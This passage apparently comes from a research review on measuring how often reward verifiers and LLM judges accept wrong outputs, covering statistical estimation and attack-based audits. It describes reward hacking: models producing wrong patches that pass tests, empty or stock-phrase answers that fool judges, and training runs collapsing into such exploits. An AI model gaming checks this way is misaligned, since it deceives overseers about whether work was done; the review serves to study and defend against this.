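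Their alternative, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a sequence of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method scores a population of activations by how close they come to producing the event, discards the low scorers, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current level. It repeats this until some activations produce the event, then multiplies the shares that survived each round. The result is reliable only if the fitted model of the activations matches the real ones. On models of one to four layers, the method usually beat the extrapolation method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted far more, the extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.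 Underestimates also matter far more when certifying a verifier, because an estimate that is too low lets a bad verifier through.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) estimate a different quantity, the number of outputs a model will produce for a given prompt before the first bad one. They train a second model to predict this number, then adjust its predictions on held-out prompts so that, for example, about 90% of new prompts produce no bad output before the predicted number. For a verifier, this could flag the prompts on which a wrong acceptance is likely to come early. The guarantee holds even if outputs for the same prompt influence one another, but the prompts must be independent draws from the same source, and the researchers must decide how many outputs to sample for each prompt before seeing any. The method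 still requires many checked outputs when failures are rare, because calibrating a prediction of 10,000 safe outputs means sampling and checking about that many for some prompts.

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a different type of guarantee by adding up probabilities instead of counting samples. A language model assigns a known probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), so the probability of a complete output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their method searches the tree of possible outputs, steering towards branches that look harmful, and sums the probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. Any harmful outputs it misses would only add to the sum, so the sum is a lower bound on their total probability even when the steering is poor. The method can therefore show that a verifier's error rate on a prompt is too high, but not that it is low enough.

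The method also assumes that once an output turns harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the method can count all of its continuations together. This assumption fails for correctness, because a solution can contain a mistake that later steps correct. Without it, the method would have to add up finished outputs one at a time, and any single long solution has a tiny probability.

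## Second view, let verifiers check one another

An expert may need two hours to label one output, whereas running a second verifier on a million rollouts takes only computing time. Proponents of this view run several verifiers on the same outputs and compare their verdicts. If one verifier accepts an output and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong, so comparing verdicts can reveal errors without gold labels. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, expect gold labels to become more expensive as models take on harder tasks. They describe doing without labels as the most ambitious response, though they do not expect it to work everywhere.

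### What disagreement proves on its own

Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of all outputs that two verifiers judge wrongly, d the share on which they disagree, and b the share on which both are wrong. Every disagreement is an error by exactly one verifier, and every shared error counts against both, so

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b.

The two error rates therefore sum to at least d, and the worse verifier is wrong on at least d/2 of the outputs. In Xin's audit, for example, two settings of one library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so at least one setting must have been wrong on at least 24.95% of them.

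The two error rates also differ by at most d. If an auditor knows that one verifier errs on at most 1% of outputs and a new verifier disagrees with it on 5%, the new one errs on between 4% and 6%.

But the verdicts don't limit the shared errors, b, among the outputs on which the verifiers agree. Two verifiers that agree on 97% of outputs may both be right on all of those or both wrong on all of them. Adding verifiers can raise the lower bound on errors, since a seven-to-two split means at least two verifiers are wrong, but a unanimous verdict doesn't show whether they are all right or all wrong.

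### Estimating error rates from agreement

To go further, an auditor has to assume something about shared errors. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given whether an output is correct, one verifier's verdict carries no information about another's.

Dawid and Skene used this assumption in 1979 to estimate the error rates of several raters who had judged the same cases. Applied to verifiers, their method has four steps:

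1. Guess each output's label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as gold labels, and compute the share of correct outputs and each verifier's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the odds that an output is correct start at π/(1 − π), where π is the share of correct outputs. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by recall / false-positive rate, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate). An acceptance multiplies the odds by 47.5 if the verifier has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, but by only 1.5 if it has 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate.

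This method needs at least three verifiers. With m verifiers there are 2m + 1 unknowns (two rates for each verifier, plus π), and the frequencies of the 2^m verdict patterns provide 2^m − 1 independent numbers. Two verifiers therefore provide three numbers for five unknowns, while three provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Even then, a second solution fits equally well, with correct and incorrect swapped. The auditor rules it out by assuming that the verifiers accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

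Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is more common in one than in the other. For verifiers, easy and hard prompts could serve as the two populations. The six unknowns are the share of correct outputs in each set, πₑ and πₕ, and each verifier's recall r and false-positive rate f. Each set has four cells that sum to one, so the two sets supply six free numbers. Under independence, the probability that both verifiers accept an output from set g is

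π_g × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − π_g) × f₁ × f₂.

For a verifier that rejects, 1 − r and 1 − f take the place of r and f.

Suppose 80% of outputs on easy prompts and 40% on hard prompts are correct. The first verifier has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and the second has 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The expected counts for 10,000 outputs from each set of prompts are as follows.

| Verdicts | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
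|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6,464 | 3,242 |
| Only the first accepts | 1,176 | 678 |
| Only the second accepts | 536 | 758 |
| Both reject | 1,824 | 5,322 |

An auditor who knows only these counts can recover all six rates:

- The first verifier accepts 76.4% of easy outputs and 39.2% of hard ones. The difference, 0.372, equals (πₑ − πₕ) × J₁, where J₁ is the first verifier's Youden's J. For the second verifier the difference is 0.30, which equals (πₑ − πₕ) × J₂.
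- The covariance of the two verdicts is the share that both accept minus the product of the two acceptance rates. It equals π(1 − π)J₁J₂, and here it is 0.1116 for easy prompts and 0.1674 for hard ones.
- Dividing each covariance by 0.372 × 0.30 removes J₁ and J₂ and leaves π(1 − π)/(πₑ − πₕ)², which is 1.0 for easy prompts and 1.5 for hard ones. Apart from the mirror image, only πₑ = 80% and πₕ = 40% fit.
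- J₁ is then 0.372/0.4 = 0.93, and the first verifier's false-positive rate is 0.764 − 0.8 × 0.93 = 2%.

But the estimates are noisy. Suppose the first verifier's false-positive rate is 0.1% and the other rates stay the same. With 25,000 outputs from each set, the standard error of the estimated false-positive rate is about 0.46 percentage points, more than four times the rate. Most of this noise comes from correct outputs that the second verifier wrongly rejects, because they fall in the same cell as the first verifier's wrong acceptances.

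The method also assumes that each verifier has the same error rates on both sets, which is doubtful when the sets differ in difficulty. If the second verifier's recall were 87.5% on easy prompts and 82.5% on hard ones, the equations would give the *first* verifier a false-positive rate of 6.5% instead of 2%.

### Weaver and FUSE

Two recent systems use these ideas to pick the best of many answers a language model has written to the same question. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which combines up to 33 openly available judging and reward models. Weaver turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection, discards the weakest verifiers, and estimates the share of correct answers from a labelled 1% of the questions. Assuming conditional independence, it then searches for the error rates that best reproduce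 how often each verifier accepts and how often each pair of verifiers gives each combination of verdicts.

Given 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct one for 87.7% of questions, averaged over four benchmarks. Majority voting was right for 72.2%, and the model's first answer was right for 68.4%. The 87.7% is probably a little too high. Lee and colleagues reran Weaver's published code and got 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, instead of the published 72.1%, which they attribute to a typo. Their figure would lower the average to about 85.7%.

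FUSE uses no labels. If the verifiers are independent, the covariance of verifiers i and j is π(1 − π)JᵢJⱼ, and the three-way covariance of i, j and k is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)JᵢJⱼJₖ. Together with the acceptance rates, these covariances determine every error rate. They can also be used to test for independence. The three-way covariance divided by the covariance of i and j is (1 − 2π)Jₖ, so for a given k it should be the same for every pair i and j. If it varies by more than chance would explain, the verifiers are not independent. FUSE adjusts each verifier's acceptance threshold to minimize this variation, then estimates the error rates.

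On Weaver's data, FUSE picked correct answers more often than Weaver in five of ten settings and less often in the other five, a good result for a method that uses no labels. Its gain over picking answers at random was much smaller on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, where FUSE scored 54.3% and random picking scored 52.1%. Weaver scored 51.2%, slightly worse than random.

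These results are weak evidence of how accurately either system estimates error rates. Picking the best answer requires only a good ranking, and a ranking can be good even when the estimated rates are far off. FUSE also estimates error rates after moving the verifiers' thresholds, but an auditor needs the error rates of the verifier that assigns the reward. The 2015 method that FUSE builds on, which assumes full independence, picked answers worse than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in seven of the ten settings.

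### How often judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested independence directly. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli computed the correlation between each two judges' errors and converted the average, 0.391, into an effective number of independent judges:

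9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At that correlation, any number of judges would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them.

Judges from different companies were still correlated. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. On one of the four datasets, the Dawid-Skene method labelled 70.7% of the items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another.

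Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. A stronger reservation is that all nine were language models, whereas a test suite and a judging model work by different mechanisms and would probably share fewer mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that nine open models gave nearly independent verdicts when grading answers to olympiad problems, but most of those models were only slightly better than chance.

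Asking one judge several times is even less informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models compare answers with reference answers, ten times per answer, under three prompts. On a balanced set of 150 answers, ten verdicts from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

They then estimated the judges' error rates from the verdicts alone, using a statistical model that assumes independence. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the statistical model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value computed from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. It treats consistency as accuracy, so a judge that repeats the same mistake ten times looks reliable.

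Zhang and Martinez add one parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the true false-positive rate in 90% of cases, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average. They reflect the uncertainty better but are of little use for telling whether a rate is 1% or 3%.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with tests that share a mechanism. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth was a bacterial culture with 99% specificity, whose errors were independent of the others'. When the analysis wrongly assumed that all five tests made errors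 independently, its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of 1,000 simulated datasets.

So the assumption most distorted the estimate for the only test that really was independent. When the culture detected an infection that all four blood tests had missed, the analysis tended to count the detection as a false alarm. An accurate answer checker grouped with four similar judging models could be misjudged in the same way.

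Allowing for dependence among infected patients raised coverage to 96.9%, but the researchers knew which tests were dependent because they had written the simulation. Treating the culture as a perfect reference was worse than assuming independence, and none of the resulting intervals contained the true sensitivity or specificity. On real data from 320 patients in Thailand, changing the model lowered one blood test's estimated specificity from 87% to 76%.

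Combining judges' verdicts as if they were independent is unsafe, even when each judge's error rates are known exactly. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three judges in which this almost always produces the wrong label. They also prove that, under some forms of dependence, the combined verdict's error rate stays substantial no matter how many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance.

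### How a shared blind spot hides

Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 proofs are correct, and 2,000 of the incorrect ones contain a circular argument that neither of two verifiers can detect. Each verifier accepts 98% of the correct proofs, 98% of the circular ones, and 1% of the other 3,000. Within each of these three groups, the two verifiers' decisions are independent.

| Proofs | Number | Accepted by each verifier |
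|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Incorrect, circular | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Incorrect for other reasons | 3,000 | 30 |

Each verifier accepts 1,990 of the 5,000 incorrect proofs, a false-positive rate of 39.8%, and has a precision of only 71.1%. Yet the two agree on 96.7% of the proofs. Their verdicts show the same pattern as those of two excellent verifiers would if 7,000 proofs were correct. If the share of proofs that look right differed between easy and hard prompts, the Hui-Walter equations would give both verifiers 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

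A third verifier with the same blind spot would not expose it. The three would be independent given whether a proof *looks* right, so they would also pass FUSE's test. Passing therefore doesn't prove that verifiers are independent given whether a proof *is* right, although failing does prove that they are dependent. More outputs would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

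### What remains without independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what the verdicts of several models can establish when their errors may depend on one another in any way. Without further information, the share of correct outputs could be anything from 0% to 100%, because any verdict patterns the auditor observes could be equally common among correct and incorrect outputs. In that case, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Assuming that correct outputs get at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones does not help, because the two could still get equally many.

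Outside evidence about accuracy does help. If a verifier's recall is at least A and its specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) is at least B, and it accepts a share w of all outputs, then the share π of correct outputs satisfies

(w + B − 1)/B ≤ π ≤ w/A.

If the acceptance rate is 40%, recall is at least 90% and the false-positive rate is at most 5%, then π lies between 36.8% and 44.4%. These bounds hold no matter how the errors depend on one another, but the evidence for A and B must come from gold labels or something equally trustworthy.

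Auditors can also gather that evidence for groups of outputs. Suppose the verifiers unanimously accept 35% of outputs and unanimously reject 55%. If gold labels show that at least 95% of the unanimously accepted outputs are correct and at least 97% of the unanimously rejected outputs are incorrect, then π is between 33% and 47%. Gold labels on the remaining 10%, where the verifiers disagree, would narrow this range. Auditors should store each verifier's verdict, not just the number of acceptances. In a toxicity-labelling task with three models, using each model's own verdicts and accuracy made the range about half as wide as using vote counts did.

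### Using disagreement to decide what to label

A second verifier can help decide which outputs to label, even for someone who distrusts every estimate made without labels. Labeling only the outputs on which two verifiers disagree is enough to tell which one makes fewer errors, because outputs that both get wrong add equally to both error rates.

Comparing recall doesn't require labels on jointly rejected outputs either. When two verifiers grade the same outputs, the ratio of their recalls is the number of correct outputs that one accepts divided by the number that the other accepts. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni et al., 2022) applies a version of this to smart speakers, which listen for a keyword and, for privacy, keep only recordings in which they detect it. In one deployment, a new detector's recall was 16% higher than the old one's in relative terms by this method, but 3% higher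 on a test set of older recordings.

Estimating absolute error rates requires labels on agreements as well. In the circular-proof example, the verifiers disagree on about 334 of the 10,000 proofs. With gold labels on all 334, an auditor would correctly conclude that the two verifiers are equally good, but would find only 69 of each verifier's 1,990 wrong acceptances. If the auditor assumed that every agreement was right, each verifier's false-positive rate would appear to be 2.2% instead of 39.8%. Discrepant resolution has the same fault, because adjudicating only the disagreements understates both verifiers' overall error rates by exactly b, the share of items on which both are wrong.

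Labeling a few proofs on which the verifiers agree would expose the problem. About 29% of the proofs that both accept are incorrect, so a random sample of 20 of these would contain at least one incorrect proof 99.9% of the time.

Petegrosso and colleagues use Neyman allocation to divide labels between agreements and disagreements. In their example, two detectors disagree on 10% of recordings, and the error rate is 20% among disagreements and 5% among agreements. The best split gives disagreements 17% of the labels, more than their share of the recordings, but most labels still go to agreements. They calculate that this saves 24% of the labels, based on an overall error rate of 8%. But the error rates of the two groups, weighted by size, average 6.5%, and at that rate the saving is only about 8%.

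A second verifier can save more labels when errors are rare and it catches most of them. In the earlier example of 100,000 rollouts, the first verifier accepted 40,000 outputs, 800 of them wrong. Suppose a second verifier rejects 2,000 of the 40,000, including 600 of the 800 wrong ones. If we label 75 of those 2,000 and 225 of the rest, we estimate precision as accurately as we would with 700 labels drawn at random from all accepted outputs. If the second verifier shared most of the first one's mistakes and caught only 100 of the 800, the best split of 300 labels would be only as accurate as 306 random ones. The estimate would still be unbiased, because we also label a sample of the outputs that both verifiers accept, which covers the errors they both miss.

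## Third view, search for the verifier's mistakes by attack

Random samples and comparisons between verifiers measure errors on outputs that a policy already writes. Proponents of attacking the verifier object that training shifts those outputs towards whatever the verifier accepts, so an error rate measured on ordinary outputs may understate the rate during training. Suppose one rollout in 100,000 contains a trick that fools the verifier. A random audit of 2,000 rollouts has a 2% chance of including one. A training run of a million rollouts will contain about ten even if the policy learns nothing from them, and each one that earns a reward makes the next more likely. Proponents therefore consider it safer to look for such tricks before training starts.

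Gupta and Joshi's survey offers some support for this view. They conclude that how often an error occurs matters less for training than whether the policy can find it and keep triggering it. They also suspect that audits of fixed outputs understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, though they know of no study that has measured this directly during training.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) used three models to judge mathematical proofs, after checking them against 90 proofs that people had graded. One judge then gave 7 points to write-ups that contained no mathematics, on all five of its readings, and justified the score by describing a complete proof. The other two gave 0. The check could not have exposed this fault because none of the 90 proofs was empty, but deliberately submitting a few empty answers probably would have.

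### Three rates that are easy to confuse

In November 2026, Rajan audited DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, in two ways, so the audit is a convenient example for separating the quantities.

| Quantity | DeepSWE result |
|---|---|
| Share of ordinary accepted outputs that are wrong | 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leaderboard models (0.9%) |
| Success rate of a named attacker with a named budget | Claude Sonnet 5.5, with one attempt blind and one after seeing the tests, got a wrong patch accepted on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) |
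| Share of tasks on which some wrong output would pass | unknown, but at least 8.0% |

The 0.9% is a natural rate, and the 8.0% is only a lower bound on the share in the last row.

That last share is probably close to 100% for most fixed test suites, because a program can pass by storing the right answers for exactly the inputs the suite checks, without solving the problem. A developer therefore learns more from how much effort it takes to find a wrong output that passes than from the fact that one exists. A report of that effort has to name the attacker, the number of attempts and what the attacker could see.

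More attempts expose more tasks where an attack works. Sonnet 5.5 successfully attacked an average of 57.8% of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks per run, and 35 tasks (71%) in at least one of three runs. If every task had been equally easy to attack and the runs independent, three runs would have reached 92%. The actual figure was lower because the attacker tended to succeed on the same tasks in each run and fail on the same others.

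Task rates vary widely across task sets. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models without access to the verifiers' code found exploits in 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks (22%) and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). Rajan also attacked 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the set that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing, and got wrong patches accepted on 23. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the checks did not establish whether it was wrong.

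### Deciding whether a passing patch is wrong

An attacker that gets a patch past the tests may simply have fixed the bug. Rajan therefore compares every passing patch on SWE-bench Verified with the reference fix:

1. Compare the changed lines, ignoring spaces and comments. A patch that matches the reference is not an exploit.
2. Have a language model write a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, marking those that the bug report describes.
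3. Run that program twice on the reference fix, and drop any input whose result changes between the two runs.
4. Run it on the patch. If any remaining result differs from the reference's, count the patch as an exploit.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed the tests. Five of those differed from the reference fix only in trivial details, and two more behaved identically to it. The remaining 18 covered 11 of the 49 tasks, which gives the 22.4% rate. Without the comparison to the reference fix, the rate would have been 28.6%.

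The comparison matters more when the attacker has not seen the answer. Rajan normally showed it the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the fix to avoid. In three runs without those lines, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) with them. The model had described one as the "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorised fixes, since the benchmark is widely published.

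Withholding the reference fix lowered the success rate from 57.8% to 32.0% of tasks. The 32.0% figure is arguably the better guide for planning a training run, because a policy does not normally see the reference fix either.

As with PatchDiff, a difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error. Counting only differences on inputs that the report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks come from the start of the dataset and cover only two software projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

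### Wrong fixes in ordinary training data

Rajan ran similar comparisons on patches from three public training sets, where nobody had asked the models to cheat. The patches had been selected for passing their tests, so the tests had functioned as a reward.

| Training set | Patches decided by execution | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) | 5.4% to 8.7% |
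| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) | 3.7% to 7.7% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) | 1.2% to 4.4% |

Execution alone would have given much higher figures. Of the 873 SWE-smith patches, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the task describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (for example, the same results in another order) and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. The review covered only patches that execution had flagged, so it could only lower the count of wrong patches.

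A second model reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the training patches. Claude models wrote the comparison programs and reviewed the results, so a misunderstanding they share would go unnoticed. The comparison programs also try only a few inputs, so they must miss some wrong patches.

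The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym rates leave out patches identical to the reference, which made up 7% and 14% of the patches in those sets. Counting them as correct would lower the two rates to about 6.4% and 4.6%. The Open-SWE-Traces rate is lower partly because its procedure was stricter, with a third model reviewing a patch only if the first two both judged it wrong. Eight patches that only one of the two judged wrong were not reviewed further, and if all eight are wrong, the rate is 4.4%.

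Natural rates can depend on the labelling method as much as attack rates depend on the attacker. For DeepSWE, Rajan cites another audit, TestJack, which generates new tests for each passing patch, keeps the tests that the reference passes, and rejects 43.5% of passing attempts, nearly fifty times Rajan's 0.9%. The two audits used different models, attempts and confirmation rules, and Rajan treats the 0.9% as a lower bound, but the gap is so large that nobody yet knows DeepSWE's natural rate to within a factor of ten.

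Leaderboard results can't settle whether cheating is widespread. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. The gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 got any patch past the tests, right or wrong, so most of it reflects which tasks are easy to pass.

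Repairing the tests is harder than breaking them. The reference fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that a model wrote to block known exploits. A model used to judge whether a test would block an exploit was right in only 31 of the 61 verdicts that could be checked by running the test. Rajan now accepts a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. A wider search of the SWE-smith data found 324 wrong fixes, and 290 of them now have such a test.

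### Fuzzing, corrupted answers and stronger tests

Some attacks can be generated without a model. The fuzzer in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* builds outputs by rule, so the correctness of each is already known, and runs them through both the verifier and a stricter version of it. Three deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83.2% of incorrect mathematical answers, 86.9% of incorrect tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 55.7% of incorrect programs. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates depend on the fuzzer as much as on the verifiers, because its test cases targeted faults that the author had put in the verifiers.

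The results on existing software are much less dramatic but more informative. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 incorrect answers. In all 10, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on the rules of the task. A standard checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 incorrect calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so its perfect score does not show that it can detect incorrect calls.

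*Before the Model Learns the Bug* also reports that random search found an exploit of the faulty mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Chance would produce about the same result if three-quarters of the prepared answers fooled the verifier, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a policy would find an exploit. Fuzzing is more useful for showing which check to add. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics verifier's false-positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false positives.

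An even simpler attack is to damage a correct answer. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, generated 603 programs to check office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos, and every program gave full marks to its reference answer. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the document. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 deducted between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item in a weighted average. The test needs only one altered file per task and no labelling. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a similar result for MathConstruct, a set of problems whose answer is a mathematical object with given properties. The verifiers accepted all 127 invalid objects in that test.

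Attacks can also produce a better verifier, which can then be used to measure the old one's natural rate of mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. For each fix, a language model first wrote tests for nearby code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches. Three models voted on whether each patch really differed from the reference, and the system added tests to reject the ones that still passed.

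Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), on 251 of the 500 tasks. Before making this count, the researchers corrected the new tests for the 53 tasks where the tests had required incidental behaviour. Excluding those tasks reduces the count to 1,683 (15.2%). An earlier strengthened suite, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%.

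Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be acceptable, since Rajan's reviewer cleared or left undecided 109 of the 169 SWE-smith patches that behaved differently on a described input. But Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so harmless differences are unlikely to explain most of the rejections.

### Meaningless answers and judging models

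The simplest attack on a judge model is an answer with no content, which is wrong by construction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed into stock opening phrases that the judge kept rewarding. They submitted ten such responses, some of them only punctuation, to a range of judges. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 66.2% on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, o1 0.9% and Claude 4 0.7%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not hold for current models. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Judges that Zhao and colleagues trained on truncated answers accepted almost none of these responses.

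Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, replaced fixed phrases with an automatic search for short, ordinary-looking strings that make a judge accept. They report three kinds of result and warn against mixing them up:

- When a string replaced the whole answer, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.
- When they appended the strings to an ordinary wrong solution, the rate was 58.1% for one specialised judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.
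- When they trained a policy against an unprotected judge without showing it any strings, 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into false positives.

In the 90% figure, a question also counts as lost if *any* string in a large pool fools the judge on it, and one pool held 936 strings. If each string fooled the judge only 0.5% of the time, independently, at least one of the 936 would still fool it on 99% of questions. The judges were much weaker than that, because the median string alone fooled them 30.3% of the time. Even so, comparing such figures requires knowing the size of the pool.

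An attack may be unnecessary if a judge already does badly on ordinary answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judge models at their default threshold accepted 18% to 55% of models' wrong answers to factual questions, error rates high enough to show up in a small random sample.

### How a small natural rate adds up

The natural rate and the results of a search are connected by the number of samples. If each output has a chance f of being wrong and accepted, the chance of at least one such output among n independent ones is

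1 − (1 − f)^n.

At f = 0.1%, this is 0.8% for a group of eight rollouts, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

The calculation depends on how the errors are spread over prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts have a 10% chance of a wrong acceptance and the rest have none, so that f is again 0.1%. A thousand outputs still have a 63% chance of including an error if each comes from its own randomly chosen prompt, but only about a 1% chance if they all come from the same randomly chosen prompt, because 99% of prompts never produce an error. If prompt i has error rate fᵢ, the chance of at least one error in a single output from each of n prompts is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

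Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that repeated sampling can reveal failures that a model's most likely answer misses. They sent 313 harmful requests to language models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases. When the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

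Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go a step further and predict the worst prompt in a large set from a small one. For a verifier, let p be the chance that the policy's output on a given prompt is wrong and accepted. The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share S of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

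log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, makes this plausible for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and converting that score back gives the forecast for p.

The method writes p as a power of ten and shrinks the exponent toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the fitted line gives p = 0.1% (10⁻³) for the worst prompt in 100 and p = 1% (10⁻²) for the worst in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

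| Number of prompts | p for the worst prompt | Exponent (10 to the minus …) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | 0.89 |

In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the tests of this type, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

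The method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the straight part of the tail. Jones and colleagues tested it with a fixed model over at most three orders of magnitude. A policy in training changes at every step, so a forecast can predict how the starting policy would behave on more prompts, but not what it will learn.

Estimating p also takes a lot of work when each wrong acceptance needs a gold label. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by computing the probability of one prepared output. They acknowledge that this proxy misses other outputs that would reveal the same information.

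Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing outputs from a copy of the model altered internally to misbehave more often. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The same approach could turn an attack on a verifier into an estimate of how often the verifier errs when no one is attacking it, if the auditor has the policy's weights and can label the outputs.

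### What an attack leaves open

Critics reply that an attacker may find outputs the policy would never write. Jones and colleagues argue that optimisation in general can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. The judge experiments illustrate both problems. Gupta and Joshi report that 88% of the false positives in the runs that Li and colleagues trained were empty outputs, so a policy that never saw the elaborate strings found something cruder.

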